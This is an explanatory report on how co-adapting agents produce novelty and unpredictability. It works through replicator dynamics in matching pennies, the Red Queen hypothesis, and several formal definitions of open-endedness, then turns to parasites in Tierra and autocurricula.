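# Open-ended complexity and unpredictability in systems of co-adapting agents

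## How learning agents change one another's problem

Co-adaptation occurs when two or more agents, or populations of agents, change in response to one another. Biologists study it in parasites and their hosts, economists in competing firms, and computer scientists in programs that train against each other. When one agent improves, it sets the others a new problem, and their responses set it a new problem. This makes co-adaptation a plausible source of open-endedness, in which a process goes on producing new things without reaching a final state, but it does not guarantee that new things will keep appearing or that the process will be hard to predict.

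The subject has become more important in practice because some AI systems keep adapting after release. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect such systems to meet one another often, partly because adapting while deployed gives agents a competitive advantage. One risk factor they list is that systems adapting to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability.

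### Agents, strategies and payoffs

The basic terms come from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and receives a payoff, a number that measures how well it did. It may be a person, a firm or a program. In evolutionary biology, a whole population is treated as the agent and reproductive success as the payoff. In a game, each agent's payoff depends on the other agents' actions as well as its own.

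Matching pennies is a simple game in which two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, the first player wins a point from the second. If they differ, the second wins a point from the first. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks the same action every time, while a mixed strategy gives each action a probability, such as 0.7 for heads. A learning rule changes the strategy over time based on the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads half of the time. Against such an opponent, heads and tails earn the same on average, so neither player gains by changing. The definition does not establish whether players who start with other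 strategies will ever reach the equilibrium.

If the second player never learns and plays heads 70 per cent of the time, the first player faces a fixed problem. Heads earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round on average, tails loses the same amount, and any sensible learning rule ends at "always heads". If the second player learns too, tails becomes the better choice for the second player as the first drifts toward heads. Once the second player plays tails more than half the time, the first player's best choice switches from heads to tails. The rules and points are the same, but the first player's problem has changed because the opponent is part of it. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, call the learner's task in such games "a moving target". One of their examples is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which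 one learns to make convincing fakes and the other learns to spot them.

### The replicator equation

An exact account of the moving target needs a particular learning rule, and theorists often start with the replicator equation. Under this rule a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Write xᵢ for the share of strategy i, uᵢ for the payoff it currently earns, and ū for the average payoff, in which each strategy counts according to its share. Then

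dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

where dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which the share changes. A strategy that does better than average gains share, and one that does worse loses it.

In biology, the shares in the replicator equation are the proportions of different types in a population whose members meet at random, and the equation describes natural selection. For a single learner, the shares are the probabilities in a mixed strategy, and the equation is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on its payoff. This is a form of no-regret learning, which means that in the long run the learner's average payoff is no worse than that of the best fixed action in hindsight. Problems that arise between two replicator learners therefore don't come from either of them learning badly.

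In the formula, the share xᵢ multiplies everything on the right-hand side, so a strategy whose share is zero stays at zero. Replicator learning therefore only moves weight among the strategies already present. New strategies have to come from a separate process, such as mutation or invention.

### Two learners in matching pennies

Let x be the probability that the first player, who wants the pennies to match, plays heads, and y the same probability for the second player, who wants them to differ. Heads earns the first player y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2y. Weighting these by x and 1 − x gives an average payoff of (2x − 1)(2y − 1). Heads therefore beats the average by 2(1 − x)(2y − 1). The replicator equation multiplies this margin by x, and the same steps with the payoffs reversed give the second player's equation:

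dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

The first player moves toward heads whenever the second favours heads (y above ½), and the second moves away from heads whenever the first favours heads.

Now consider the product H = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). Its logarithm is the sum of ln[x(1 − x)] and ln[y(1 − y)], and the rate of change of each part follows from the two equations:

d/dt ln[x(1 − x)] = (1 − 2x)(4y − 2) = −2(2x − 1)(2y − 1)

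d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = −(1 − 2y)(4x − 2) = +2(2x − 1)(2y − 1)

The two rates cancel, so H stays constant for as long as the players go on learning.

This determines the long-run behaviour. Each pair (x, y) is a point in a square. H reaches its maximum of 1/16 at the centre, which is the equilibrium, and falls to zero along the edges. Each value in between corresponds to a closed loop around the centre, and the starting point determines which loop the players follow. Away from the edges, both rates of change are zero only at the centre, so players who start on a loop keep going round it, returning to their exact starting point each time.

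Suppose the players start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, where H = 0.04. The first player favours heads, so the second shifts toward tails. By the time y has dropped to 0.2, the first player has fallen back to x = 0.5 and is still moving toward tails. The pair then passes through x = 0.2, y = 0.5 and x = 0.5, y = 0.8 before returning to the start. Neither player profits over a full lap. The first player's payoff at each moment, (2x − 1)(2y − 1), is minus one half of the rate of change of ln[x(1 − x)]. Because ln[x(1 − x)] returns to its starting value after every lap, the payoff over a lap averages exactly zero.

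Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, set out a general version of the matching pennies result, which covers every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives each action some probability. Replicator learners in such a game stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. With more than two actions, the path may not close exactly, but it keeps returning close to where it started. The strategies averaged over time converge to the equilibrium, so an observer who saw only long-run averages would wrongly conclude that the players had settled down.

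A frictionless pendulum moves in a similar way. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) establishes an exact link to physics for a related learning rule, gradient descent, which in matching pennies obeys the same equations as a mass on a spring. Unlike an ideal spring, the replicator version takes longer to complete a lap the farther out the players start, and *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the lap time grows without limit near the edge.

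The perfect loop is fragile, though. When Engel and Piliouras add random noise to the payoffs, the conserved quantity is lost, and even weak noise eventually drives the players toward the corners of the square, where they spend almost all their time playing nearly pure strategies. Learning in discrete steps instead of continuously can also push the players away from the equilibrium. These effects matter a great deal for understanding how real learners behave, but they don't produce novelty, because the players have only the two actions they started with, however long they keep adapting.

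### The Red Queen hypothesis

The idea that co-adaptation might never stop is best known from biology. In "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973), the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued from the fossil record that a group's chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. This is surprising, because if adaptation makes species better at surviving, old groups should be safer than young ones. Van Valen explained the pattern by proposing that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are adapting too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place.

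Under the Red Queen hypothesis, a population whose environment is made up of evolving enemies keeps evolving without any outside push, because each adaptation meets a counter-adaptation. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with the view it replaced, which pictured evolution as climbing a hill. In that view, a population approaches the best form for its environment and slows to a halt until the environment changes. When enemies evolve too, the hill itself moves, and average relative fitness stays where it was. The players in matching pennies are in much the same position, since they average zero points a lap however fast they learn.

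Van Valen's extinction law was controversial from early on, and Nautilus (2025) reported a University of Zurich study of some 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years that found younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out than older ones. His Red Queen hypothesis has fared better as an account of how particular enemies evolve, and Brockhurst and colleagues cite a good deal of field and laboratory evidence for it. Some still oppose it as a general account of evolution, arguing that most interactions between species hold traits steady.

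Biologists first took the Red Queen's "running" to mean unbounded evolution and now also apply the name to oscillations, according to *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns by how the two sides interact. When a parasite must match its host's genotype to infect it, common host types suffer most and rare ones escape until they become common themselves. This resembles the game of matching pennies and typically produces oscillations. When the outcome depends on which side has more of something, such as a newt's toxin against a snake's resistance to it, the result is an arms race in which each side's improvement makes further improvement by the other worthwhile. In the third pattern, the victim evolves novel forms to escape its pursuer, and the chase involves many traits at once.

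Coevolution only sometimes produces a sustained increase in the traits involved, and a single pair of species can shift from escalation to change without escalation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became steadily more resistant and the viruses steadily more infectious. Then this arms race stopped, apparently because greater resistance had begun to do the bacteria more harm than good. Both populations kept evolving, with one specialised type replacing another, but neither resistance nor infectivity rose any further.

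### Change, growth and prediction

Three questions therefore need separate answers for any system of co-adapting agents. Does change continue? Does complexity grow? Can anyone predict the course?

Whether change continues depends largely on the system's attractors. An attractor is a set of states that a system settles toward from a range of starting points. It may be a single point, where change dies out, a cycle, or a chaotic set, where the system never repeats itself and small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. One family of models can contain more than one kind of attractor. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity* simulates competing species with two evolving traits. For most settings of the competition the community comes to rest, but for some it cycles indefinitely, and related models with more traits can be chaotic. In matching pennies, a small disturbance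 moves the players to a neighbouring loop and they do not return, so the loops are not attractors.

Predictability is not evidence for or against open-endedness. In the same game, someone who knows the exact starting point of two noiseless replicator learners can calculate where they will be at any later time. A small error in the starting point puts the forecast on a neighbouring loop with a slightly different lap time, so the forecast gradually drifts out of step. In other games, learners behave chaotically and the forecast fails much sooner, but they still choose from a fixed list of actions and never add new ones. Similarly, each toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but the result is always heads or tails. A machine that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on keeps producing new numbers of ever greater length, yet the next one is always easy to predict.

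Growth in complexity is the hardest of the three to define because it depends on how complexity is measured. The complexity of the counting machine's output grows without end if the measure is the number of digits. It hardly grows if the measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence so far, since that program needs only a few lines of code and a stopping point. This second measure also gives its highest scores to random strings, which few people would call intricate. The result for the two penny players depends on the measure too. The number of actions open to them stays at two, while the evenness of each player's mix rises and falls during every lap. The written record of their play gets longer forever, although anyone with the two equations and the starting point could reproduce all of it.

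## Formal definitions of open-endedness

Novelty, like complexity, depends on who measures it and how. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, roughly define open-endedness as "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity", but this phrase doesn't specify what counts as either. Others have tried to replace it with a condition that can be checked or proved. The four definitions below classify some very simple systems differently, and under each, at least one system that few people would call creative counts as open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues take a separate approach, tying open-endedness to growth in complexity and to undecidability.

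### Something new after any time

The loosest of the four comes from Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call anything that generates items over time a process, and the items tokens. A token can be an organism, a policy, a goal or a number. An observer considers the process open-ended if

for every time t there is a later time t′ at which the process generates a token that is new to the observer.

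The observer may be a person or an algorithm with some measure of novelty. If the process has generated N distinct tokens by time t, it will have generated at least N + 1 at some later time. The same reasoning applies from that time on, so the number of distinct tokens has no upper limit.

The machine that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on passes this test. A coin fails it if the tokens are single tosses, because a toss has only two outcomes. For the two replicator learners in matching pennies, the result depends on how often the observer looks and how precisely they measure. An observer who watches continuously sees nothing new after the first lap, but one who looks once a second will usually find a slightly different pair of strategies each time. If the lap time is an irrational number of seconds and this second observer has unlimited precision, no pair ever repeats and the process counts as open-ended.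 If the observer rounds each probability to two decimal places, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, so new ones must eventually stop appearing.

Sigaud and colleagues wanted to distinguish learning forever from learning new things forever. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. David Abel and colleagues had earlier defined a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop changing their policies. An agent could do that by switching forever among a few policies it already has.

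Sigaud and colleagues admit that trivial processes can satisfy their definition. In one of their examples, an agent aims to count to ever higher numbers. Another agent aims for ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it, so every target is new although all lie in a narrow band. They suggest that a demanding observer could insist on tokens that are "substantially new", but the observer must then decide what counts as substantially new. They also suggest requiring new kinds of goal as well as new goals, so that an agent that has been pursuing speeds moves on to, for example, heights. But they acknowledge that a process can keep producing trivial kinds of goal too. Their definition also doesn't require the agent to get better at what it does.

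No finite record can settle whether a process meets the condition, because new tokens might start or stop appearing after the record ends. Sigaud and colleagues propose plotting the number of distinct goals against time and extrapolating. The agent is open-ended if the curve grows logarithmically or faster, and not if it levels off. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. For example, ln(1 + t) grows without limit and 1000[1 − (1 + t)^(−1/1000)] never exceeds 1,000, yet after 22,000 steps they differ by only half a per cent.

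### Outlasting an isolated system

A machine that counts forever needs ever more memory to hold the digits. With a fixed memory and no outside influence, any deterministic machine must eventually repeat itself. If it has N possible states, at least one state must occur twice in any N + 1 successive steps. Since each state determines the next, the same states then follow in the same order, and the machine repeats this cycle forever.

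A row of w cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 2^w possible states, so it must begin to repeat within 2^w steps. That limit is 128 steps for seven cells and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for 100 cells, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A limit that distant may not matter in practice. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* describes biological evolution as effectively open-ended on geological timescales because the biosphere, though finite, has produced new forms for roughly four billion years without any clear sign of saturation.

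Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, use the repetition limit as a yardstick. They divide a system into two interacting parts, which they call the organism and the environment, and ask whether contact with the environment lets the organism do what it could not do alone. Their definition has two conditions:

- Unbounded evolution: t_r > t_P or t_r′ > t_P. Here t_r is the time before the organism's sequence of states repeats, t_r′ is the same for the sequence of rules it follows, and t_P is the longest that an equivalent isolated system could run before repeating, which is 2^w steps for w cells.
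- Innovation: no isolated system of the same size could produce the organism's sequence of states, whatever fixed rule it followed and whatever state it started from.

A system must meet both conditions to count as open-ended. The innovation condition excludes trivial cases. A small part of a large system may show new patterns for a very long time, but if one fixed rule accounts for everything in that part, the novelty enters only across its boundary.

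Adams and colleagues tested the definition on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update together. A rule sets each cell's next state, 0 or 1, based on the current states of the cell and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An ordinary automaton always uses the same rule, but Adams and colleagues let the organism's rule change at every step, in one of three ways.

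In the state-dependent version, the program compares how often each pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment. If a pattern present in the organism is at least as common there as in the environment, the program flips the corresponding entry in the organism's rule. The new rule therefore depends on the organism's state, its previous rule and the environment's state. In the externally driven version, the environment has eight cells, and their contents simply become the eight entries of the organism's rule. In the random version, each entry flips with probability one half at every step. These are the percentages of sampled runs that met both conditions:

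| Cells in the organism | State-dependent (environment of equal size) | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

External driving works best for small organisms and less well for larger ones, and Adams and colleagues found no successes with eight or more cells. The eight-cell environment is a fixed-rule automaton that usually repeats well within its limit of 256 steps, and this limit carries over to the organism. A larger environment would need a new way of being translated into an eight-entry rule. Under random changes, every organism ended up switching between all 0s and all 1s.

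The state-dependent version compares proportions, so the same procedure works with an environment of any size. For a seven-cell organism, the share of successful runs rose from zero when the environment was half as wide as the organism to 5.34 per cent when it was two and a half times as wide. Adams and colleagues call a mechanism scalable if enlarging the system can produce more open-ended cases without changing the mechanism, and only the state-dependent version met this definition. The benefit of a larger environment is much clearer than any trend with organism size. The evidence covers only five organism sizes, and when the organism and environment were equally wide, the share of successful runs varied erratically across those sizes, from 3.41 per cent to 0.03 and back up to 1.06.

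In the state-dependent version, even an "unbounded" organism must eventually repeat. With seven cells on each side, the organism's cells, its rule and the environment's cells amount to 22 binary digits, so the pair must repeat within 2²² = 4,194,304 steps. "Unbounded" means only that the organism has gone more than 128 steps without repeating. The organism's behaviour also never changes the environment. Adams and colleagues expect richer dynamics with feedback but did not test it, so their experiment does not cover co-adaptation.

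Matching pennies shows why the two conditions belong together. If one replicator learner is the organism and the other is its environment, the organism swings back and forth, which no learner does against a fixed opponent. It therefore meets the innovation condition, even though it repeats the same cycle forever. Adams and colleagues leave unbounded evolution undefined for systems with infinitely many states and suggest using the amount of innovation as a stand-in, but that would be misleading in matching pennies.

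### Novel and learnable

More than 99 per cent of the runs with random rule changes met the innovation condition, so the condition does little to exclude noise. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) try to exclude noise by requiring that an observer can learn from what the system produces. Their definition formalizes the researcher Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises its observers in a way that makes sense afterwards.

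A system produces a sequence of artefacts, numbered by time. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time t builds a statistical model from them and uses it to predict artefact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction misses, and E stands for the average over any randomness in the artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

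Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The novelty condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t and requires that, for any future artefact, some later one is harder to predict. The learnability condition fixes the artefact instead and requires the prediction to improve with each additional artefact the observer sees. The novelty condition doesn't require losses to grow without limit. If the expected loss on artefact T were 1 − 1/T for an observer whose knowledge is fixed, each artefact would be harder to predict than the last, but by a shrinking margin, and the loss would stay below 1.

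Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a noisy television, a standard example in research on machine curiosity. In their account, a television showing uniform random noise is learnable at first, as the observer gradually works out the distribution of the noise, but offers no novelty once the observer's model has converged. Under their formula, however, the noise fails the novelty condition from the start, because no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so an observer frozen at any time t makes the same forecast for all later frames and has the same expected loss on each.

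Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary distribution. Every switch may bring novelty, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues apply the first argument to foundation models, the large models that underlie current AI systems. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who can model that dataset. They acknowledge that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when the model responds to new context.

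Whether a system is open-ended always depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien expert, who finds nothing new in them. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could study to improve. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. An oracle that already knew an equilibrium strategy for Go, and judged each new version of the program by its win rate against that strategy, would find no version novel.

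Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets the definition however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended with horizon τ if it meets it for t and T below τ. In their example, someone reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Learnability lasts until the reader's memory is full. After that, the reader may forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder than before. They also put the horizon of AdA, an agent trained on billions of simulated tasks, at about a month of training. The finite definition needs some loosening near the horizon because, taken literally, it requires the last artefact before the horizon to be followed by a less predictable one beyond it.

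### A log of coin flips

The noisy television fails because its frames are equally hard to predict. A small change in what counts as an artefact removes that obstacle. The following test is original to this report and does not come from Hughes and colleagues.

Someone flips a fair coin once a second and writes each result at the end of a log. Artefact T is the whole log after T flips. Let the loss be the number of bits of surprise, where the observer pays log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome to which the model gave probability p. An observer who has seen t flips knows the first t entries of log T and can only guess the other T − t, each of which costs one bit. Therefore

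E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t.

After 10 flips, the observer expects a loss of 5 bits on log 15 and 6 bits on log 16. Every log is followed by a harder one, so novelty holds. After 12 flips, the expected loss on log 15 has fallen to 3 bits, so learnability holds too. Both inequalities hold for all t and T, so the coin log is infinitely open-ended. If each artefact is instead a single flip of the same coin, the expected loss is always one bit and both inequalities fail.

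The observer remembers many past flips but has learned nothing about the next one. Hughes and colleagues say that taking the expectation removes this kind of uncertainty, which they call aleatoric because it comes from chance rather than ignorance. But an expectation averages over chance outcomes without subtracting the uncertainty they cause. This makes no difference for the television, because every frame contains the same amount of noise, but in the log the noise accumulates. Hughes and colleagues also give an alternative definition based on compression, which measures how many bits the observer needs to record an artefact. It gives the same result, since the observer needs T − t bits to record the unseen part of log T.

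Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose the loss function, and so decide which features of an artefact are worth learning about. A better choice might avoid this result, but both inequalities still hold under some obvious alternatives. Counting wrong guesses instead of bits gives an expected loss of (T − t)/2. Dividing the surprise by the length of the log gives 1 − t/T, which never exceeds one, and the inequalities then hold from the first flip on.

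Other loss functions do exclude the log. The observer could score only what each artefact adds to the one before, which makes the loss always one bit. Or the observer could subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, as Hughes and colleagues suggest for practical use, which makes the loss always zero. However, Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artefacts and invent more agreeable ones. A general policy of subtracting noise satisfies that rule, but it has a drawback.

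POET, which Hughes and colleagues give as an example of an open-ended system, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that learn to cross them. They attribute its novelty to random mutation of the courses and its learnability to the small size of each mutation, which makes a course's ancestry a good guide to its present form. These reasons apply equally to a random walk. If a marker moves one step left or right at random each second, the best forecast of its future position is its current one, and the expected squared error after T − t more steps is T − t. An observer who subtracts the novelty due to chance would also discard much of POET's novelty. POET differs from the random walk because it selects challenging courses from among the mutated ones, but neither inequality in the definition refers to selection.

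The coin log has a precedent in research on artificial life. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) discusses a simple evolving program by Arend Hintze. The paper that introduced the program claims that it meets all the requirements proposed for open-ended evolution, and concludes that researchers should focus on defining complexity and diversity properly.

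### Information that earns reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to novelty and learnability as criteria for open-endedness on more general grounds: an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. The coin log is an extreme case, because someone predicting the next flip is right half the time whether the log is empty or a million entries long.

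Their own definition therefore measures information by what it earns. It covers bandit problems, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. In each round an agent chooses an action and receives a reward whose average depends on the action and on an unknown quantity θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ needed to choose an action that earns ρ on average:

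B_ρ = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and A, which measures how much the choice of action reflects θ. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which the agent may approach but never reach. Zhu and Van Roy measure information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose one of two slot machines always pays 1 and the other always pays nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random earns 0.5 on average, so B₀.₅ = 0. Earning 1 every time takes one bit, which is enough to identify the right machine. Earning 0.75 on average takes only about 0.19 bits, because the agent can choose the wrong machine a quarter of the time.

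The next step is to average the bit-equivalent over the first T rounds, using the reward that the agent π expects in each:

B̄_T(π) = (1/T) × (the sum over rounds 1 to T of the bit-equivalent of that round's expected reward).

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make B̄_T grow at least in proportion to T. Since B̄_T is an average, the agent must keep reaching reward levels that require more and more information, at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.

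A bandit with finitely many arms, or actions, can't satisfy this. Naming one of n actions takes at most log n nats, so the choice of action can't contain more information than that about anything. With ten arms, the bit-equivalent never exceeds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, however long the agent plays. This limit holds even if the agent learns an infinite amount of information about the environment. For example, if an arm always gives the same reward, which can be any real number between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but the agent still only has to pick one of ten arms.

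Infinitely many arms are not enough either. Zhu and Van Roy show that B̄_T is at most log T if the arms' average payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. This is because an agent can try at most T arms in T rounds, and all the untried ones look alike. The limit is about 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds, and it rises more and more slowly.

The environment that passes is called the insatiable linear bandit. In each action, the agent selects any finite number of items from an endless list. Each item has a fixed hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the selected values plus some noise. Only about 16 per cent of the items have positive values, so an agent that selects without knowledge loses one point per item on average. It can get a higher reward only by learning which items are good, and there are always more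 items to learn about.

To select items whose average value is μ above the mean of −1, an agent in this environment needs at least μ²/2 nats of information per selected item, by a standard fact about normal distributions. Each selected item then adds μ − 1 to the expected reward. Because μ²/2 − 2(μ − 1) = (μ − 2)²/2 is never negative, each point of expected reward requires at least 2 nats. Steady growth in reward therefore requires steady growth in useful information.

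Standard methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, draws a plausible value for every unknown and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. It draws a positive value for about 16 per cent of the items it has no information about, and selects them all. Their true average is −1, so the expected reward falls without limit as the algorithm considers more of the list. If the designer restricts the agent to the first M items, its bit-equivalent can't exceed M log 2. Zhu and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling succeeds if the number of items it considers grows on a suitable schedule, and that no agent can do better than growth in proportion to T.

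Reward doesn't have to grow without limit. In a variant, the agent either wins or loses each round, and the total value of its selection only sets the probability of winning. The expected reward can never exceed one, but the environment still counts as open-ended under this definition because the agent needs more information each time it raises that probability, even when the improvements become tiny.

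Zhu and Van Roy's definition is right to exclude the coin log, but it still admits rather monotonous cases such as the insatiable bandit, where the only question about each item is whether it is worth having. A more serious limitation for co-adapting agents is that the definition assumes θ stays fixed, which rules out opponents that learn. It therefore can't be applied to matching pennies played by two learners. Zhu and Van Roy list environments that change over time as future work. A player with two actions would presumably fail any extension that kept the log n bound, because that bound depends only on the number of actions.

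### Whether open-endedness can be measured

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham think that attempts to quantify open-endedness are misguided. Any measure depends on a model of what the system does, such as a list of its possible states or a set of features to count. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside the model, and the measure will not detect it.

Their argument fits an earlier scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* summarises. In that scheme, variation is novelty that the current model allows for. Innovation changes the model, for instance by adding a new type of component, and emergence changes the concepts in which the model is written. Only a system that keeps producing innovation and emergence is open-ended, and this is very hard to achieve. Each innovation enlarges the space of possibilities, but exploring the enlarged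 space is only variation. If one of the penny players invented a third action, the pair (x, y) would no longer describe the game, and an observer who kept plotting points in the square would miss the innovation.

Stepney and Hickinbotham still use measures in their study of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which an arms race with parasites led to a range of innovative behaviour. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that the pair began with measures that suit any system, including activity statistics, and then devised others to analyse the particular innovations they had found. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that studying any open-ended system will require both steps. The same editorial describes a contrasting proposal by Alastair Channon, a test procedure that combines five methods and classifies a system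 by its trends in adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity.

Hughes and colleagues reply that their definition becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. Researchers could then test it experimentally, for example by measuring how well people predict a system's next artefact, or by using a language model as the judge. They add that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction. This idealised method weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours simpler ones.

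This answers the complaint that open-endedness is subjective, but only partly answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. Someone still has to encode each artefact as data before any observer can predict it, and that encoding is itself a model that the system might outgrow. Observers could also agree on the wrong answer. A Solomonoff inductor can't get its average prediction loss on a fair coin below one bit per flip, so it would rate the coin log about as open-ended as any other observer does.

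The objection is stronger against some definitions than others. Adams and colleagues can check in finite time whether an automaton meets their definition by running it until it repeats, but only because they specified all its states and rules beforehand. Zhu and Van Roy can prove that an environment is open-ended because they wrote down its equations. In both cases someone knows in advance everything the system could do, and Stepney and Hickinbotham say an observer of a truly open-ended system will lack this knowledge. For such systems, measurements can support claims about the novelty of certain features over a certain period, but broader claims require extrapolation.

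| Definition | Relative to whom or what | Over what horizon | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigaud and colleagues | Any observer with a standard of novelty | Infinite | Processes with finitely many distinct tokens, even if they never stop changing |
| Adams and colleagues | An isolated system of the same size | Longer than that system could run before repeating | Isolated finite deterministic systems, and subsystems whose behaviour one fixed rule explains |
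| Hughes and colleagues | An observer with a predictive model and a loss function fixed in advance | Infinite, or finite up to a stated τ | Unchanging noise, and novelty from which the observer cannot learn |
| Zhu and Van Roy | An agent that earns rewards in a fixed but unknown environment | Infinite, judged by the rate of growth | Environments with finitely many actions, and information that earns nothing |

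## How co-adaptation produces new complexity

New variants come from mutation, trial and error, or deliberate invention. Co-adaptation changes what it takes to succeed, so a variant that was useless against earlier opponents may do well against the current ones.

### Parasites in Tierra

When one side in an arms race finds an advantage, the other side's old strategy starts to fail. Selection or learning then favours any variant that counters the advantage. As the counter spreads, it may create new options, because later strategies can build on it or exploit it. Without new options, the two sides can only repeat the same few moves, as in matching pennies.

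An early example comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Its memory fills with short programs that copy themselves and compete for space and processor time. Random changes to the code act as mutations, and when the memory is full, a routine called the reaper deletes old or defective programs. Ray gave the programs no goal beyond surviving and reproducing.

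He started with a program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs take less time to copy, and parasites soon appeared that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. An account published by Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, describes what tended to happen next. Some hosts became immune by no longer keeping a record of their own size and location, so a parasite that ran their code could no longer locate its own beginning and end. Immune hosts had the disadvantage of having to measure themselves again before every copy, but they often spread and devastated the parasites. In some runs, parasites then evolved that got round the defence by also measuring themselves again. Some hosts became hyper-parasites, which let a parasite run their code and then took over its processor time.

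These adaptations had to evolve in a certain order, because a parasite needs a neighbour with copying code and a hyper-parasite needs parasites. Hyper-parasites then evolved into groups whose members could reproduce only near one another, and cheats exploited this cooperation by slipping in between neighbours. Ray had not planned any of this. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

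Tierra is weak evidence of growing complexity, though. The sequence of types is a qualitative description, and program length, the most obvious measure, shows no clear trend. According to Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The largest had more than 23,000, but the larger sizes soon went extinct. Russell Standish later measured the information content of Tierra's organisms and found no growth in complexity. Ray used Tierra to study how parasites increase the diversity of a community, but a community can gain types without any of them becoming more complex.

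### Where new challenges come from

Someone who practises a task alone may eventually master it and have nothing left to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire game on a Go board, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it can't improve. If a second player adds white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

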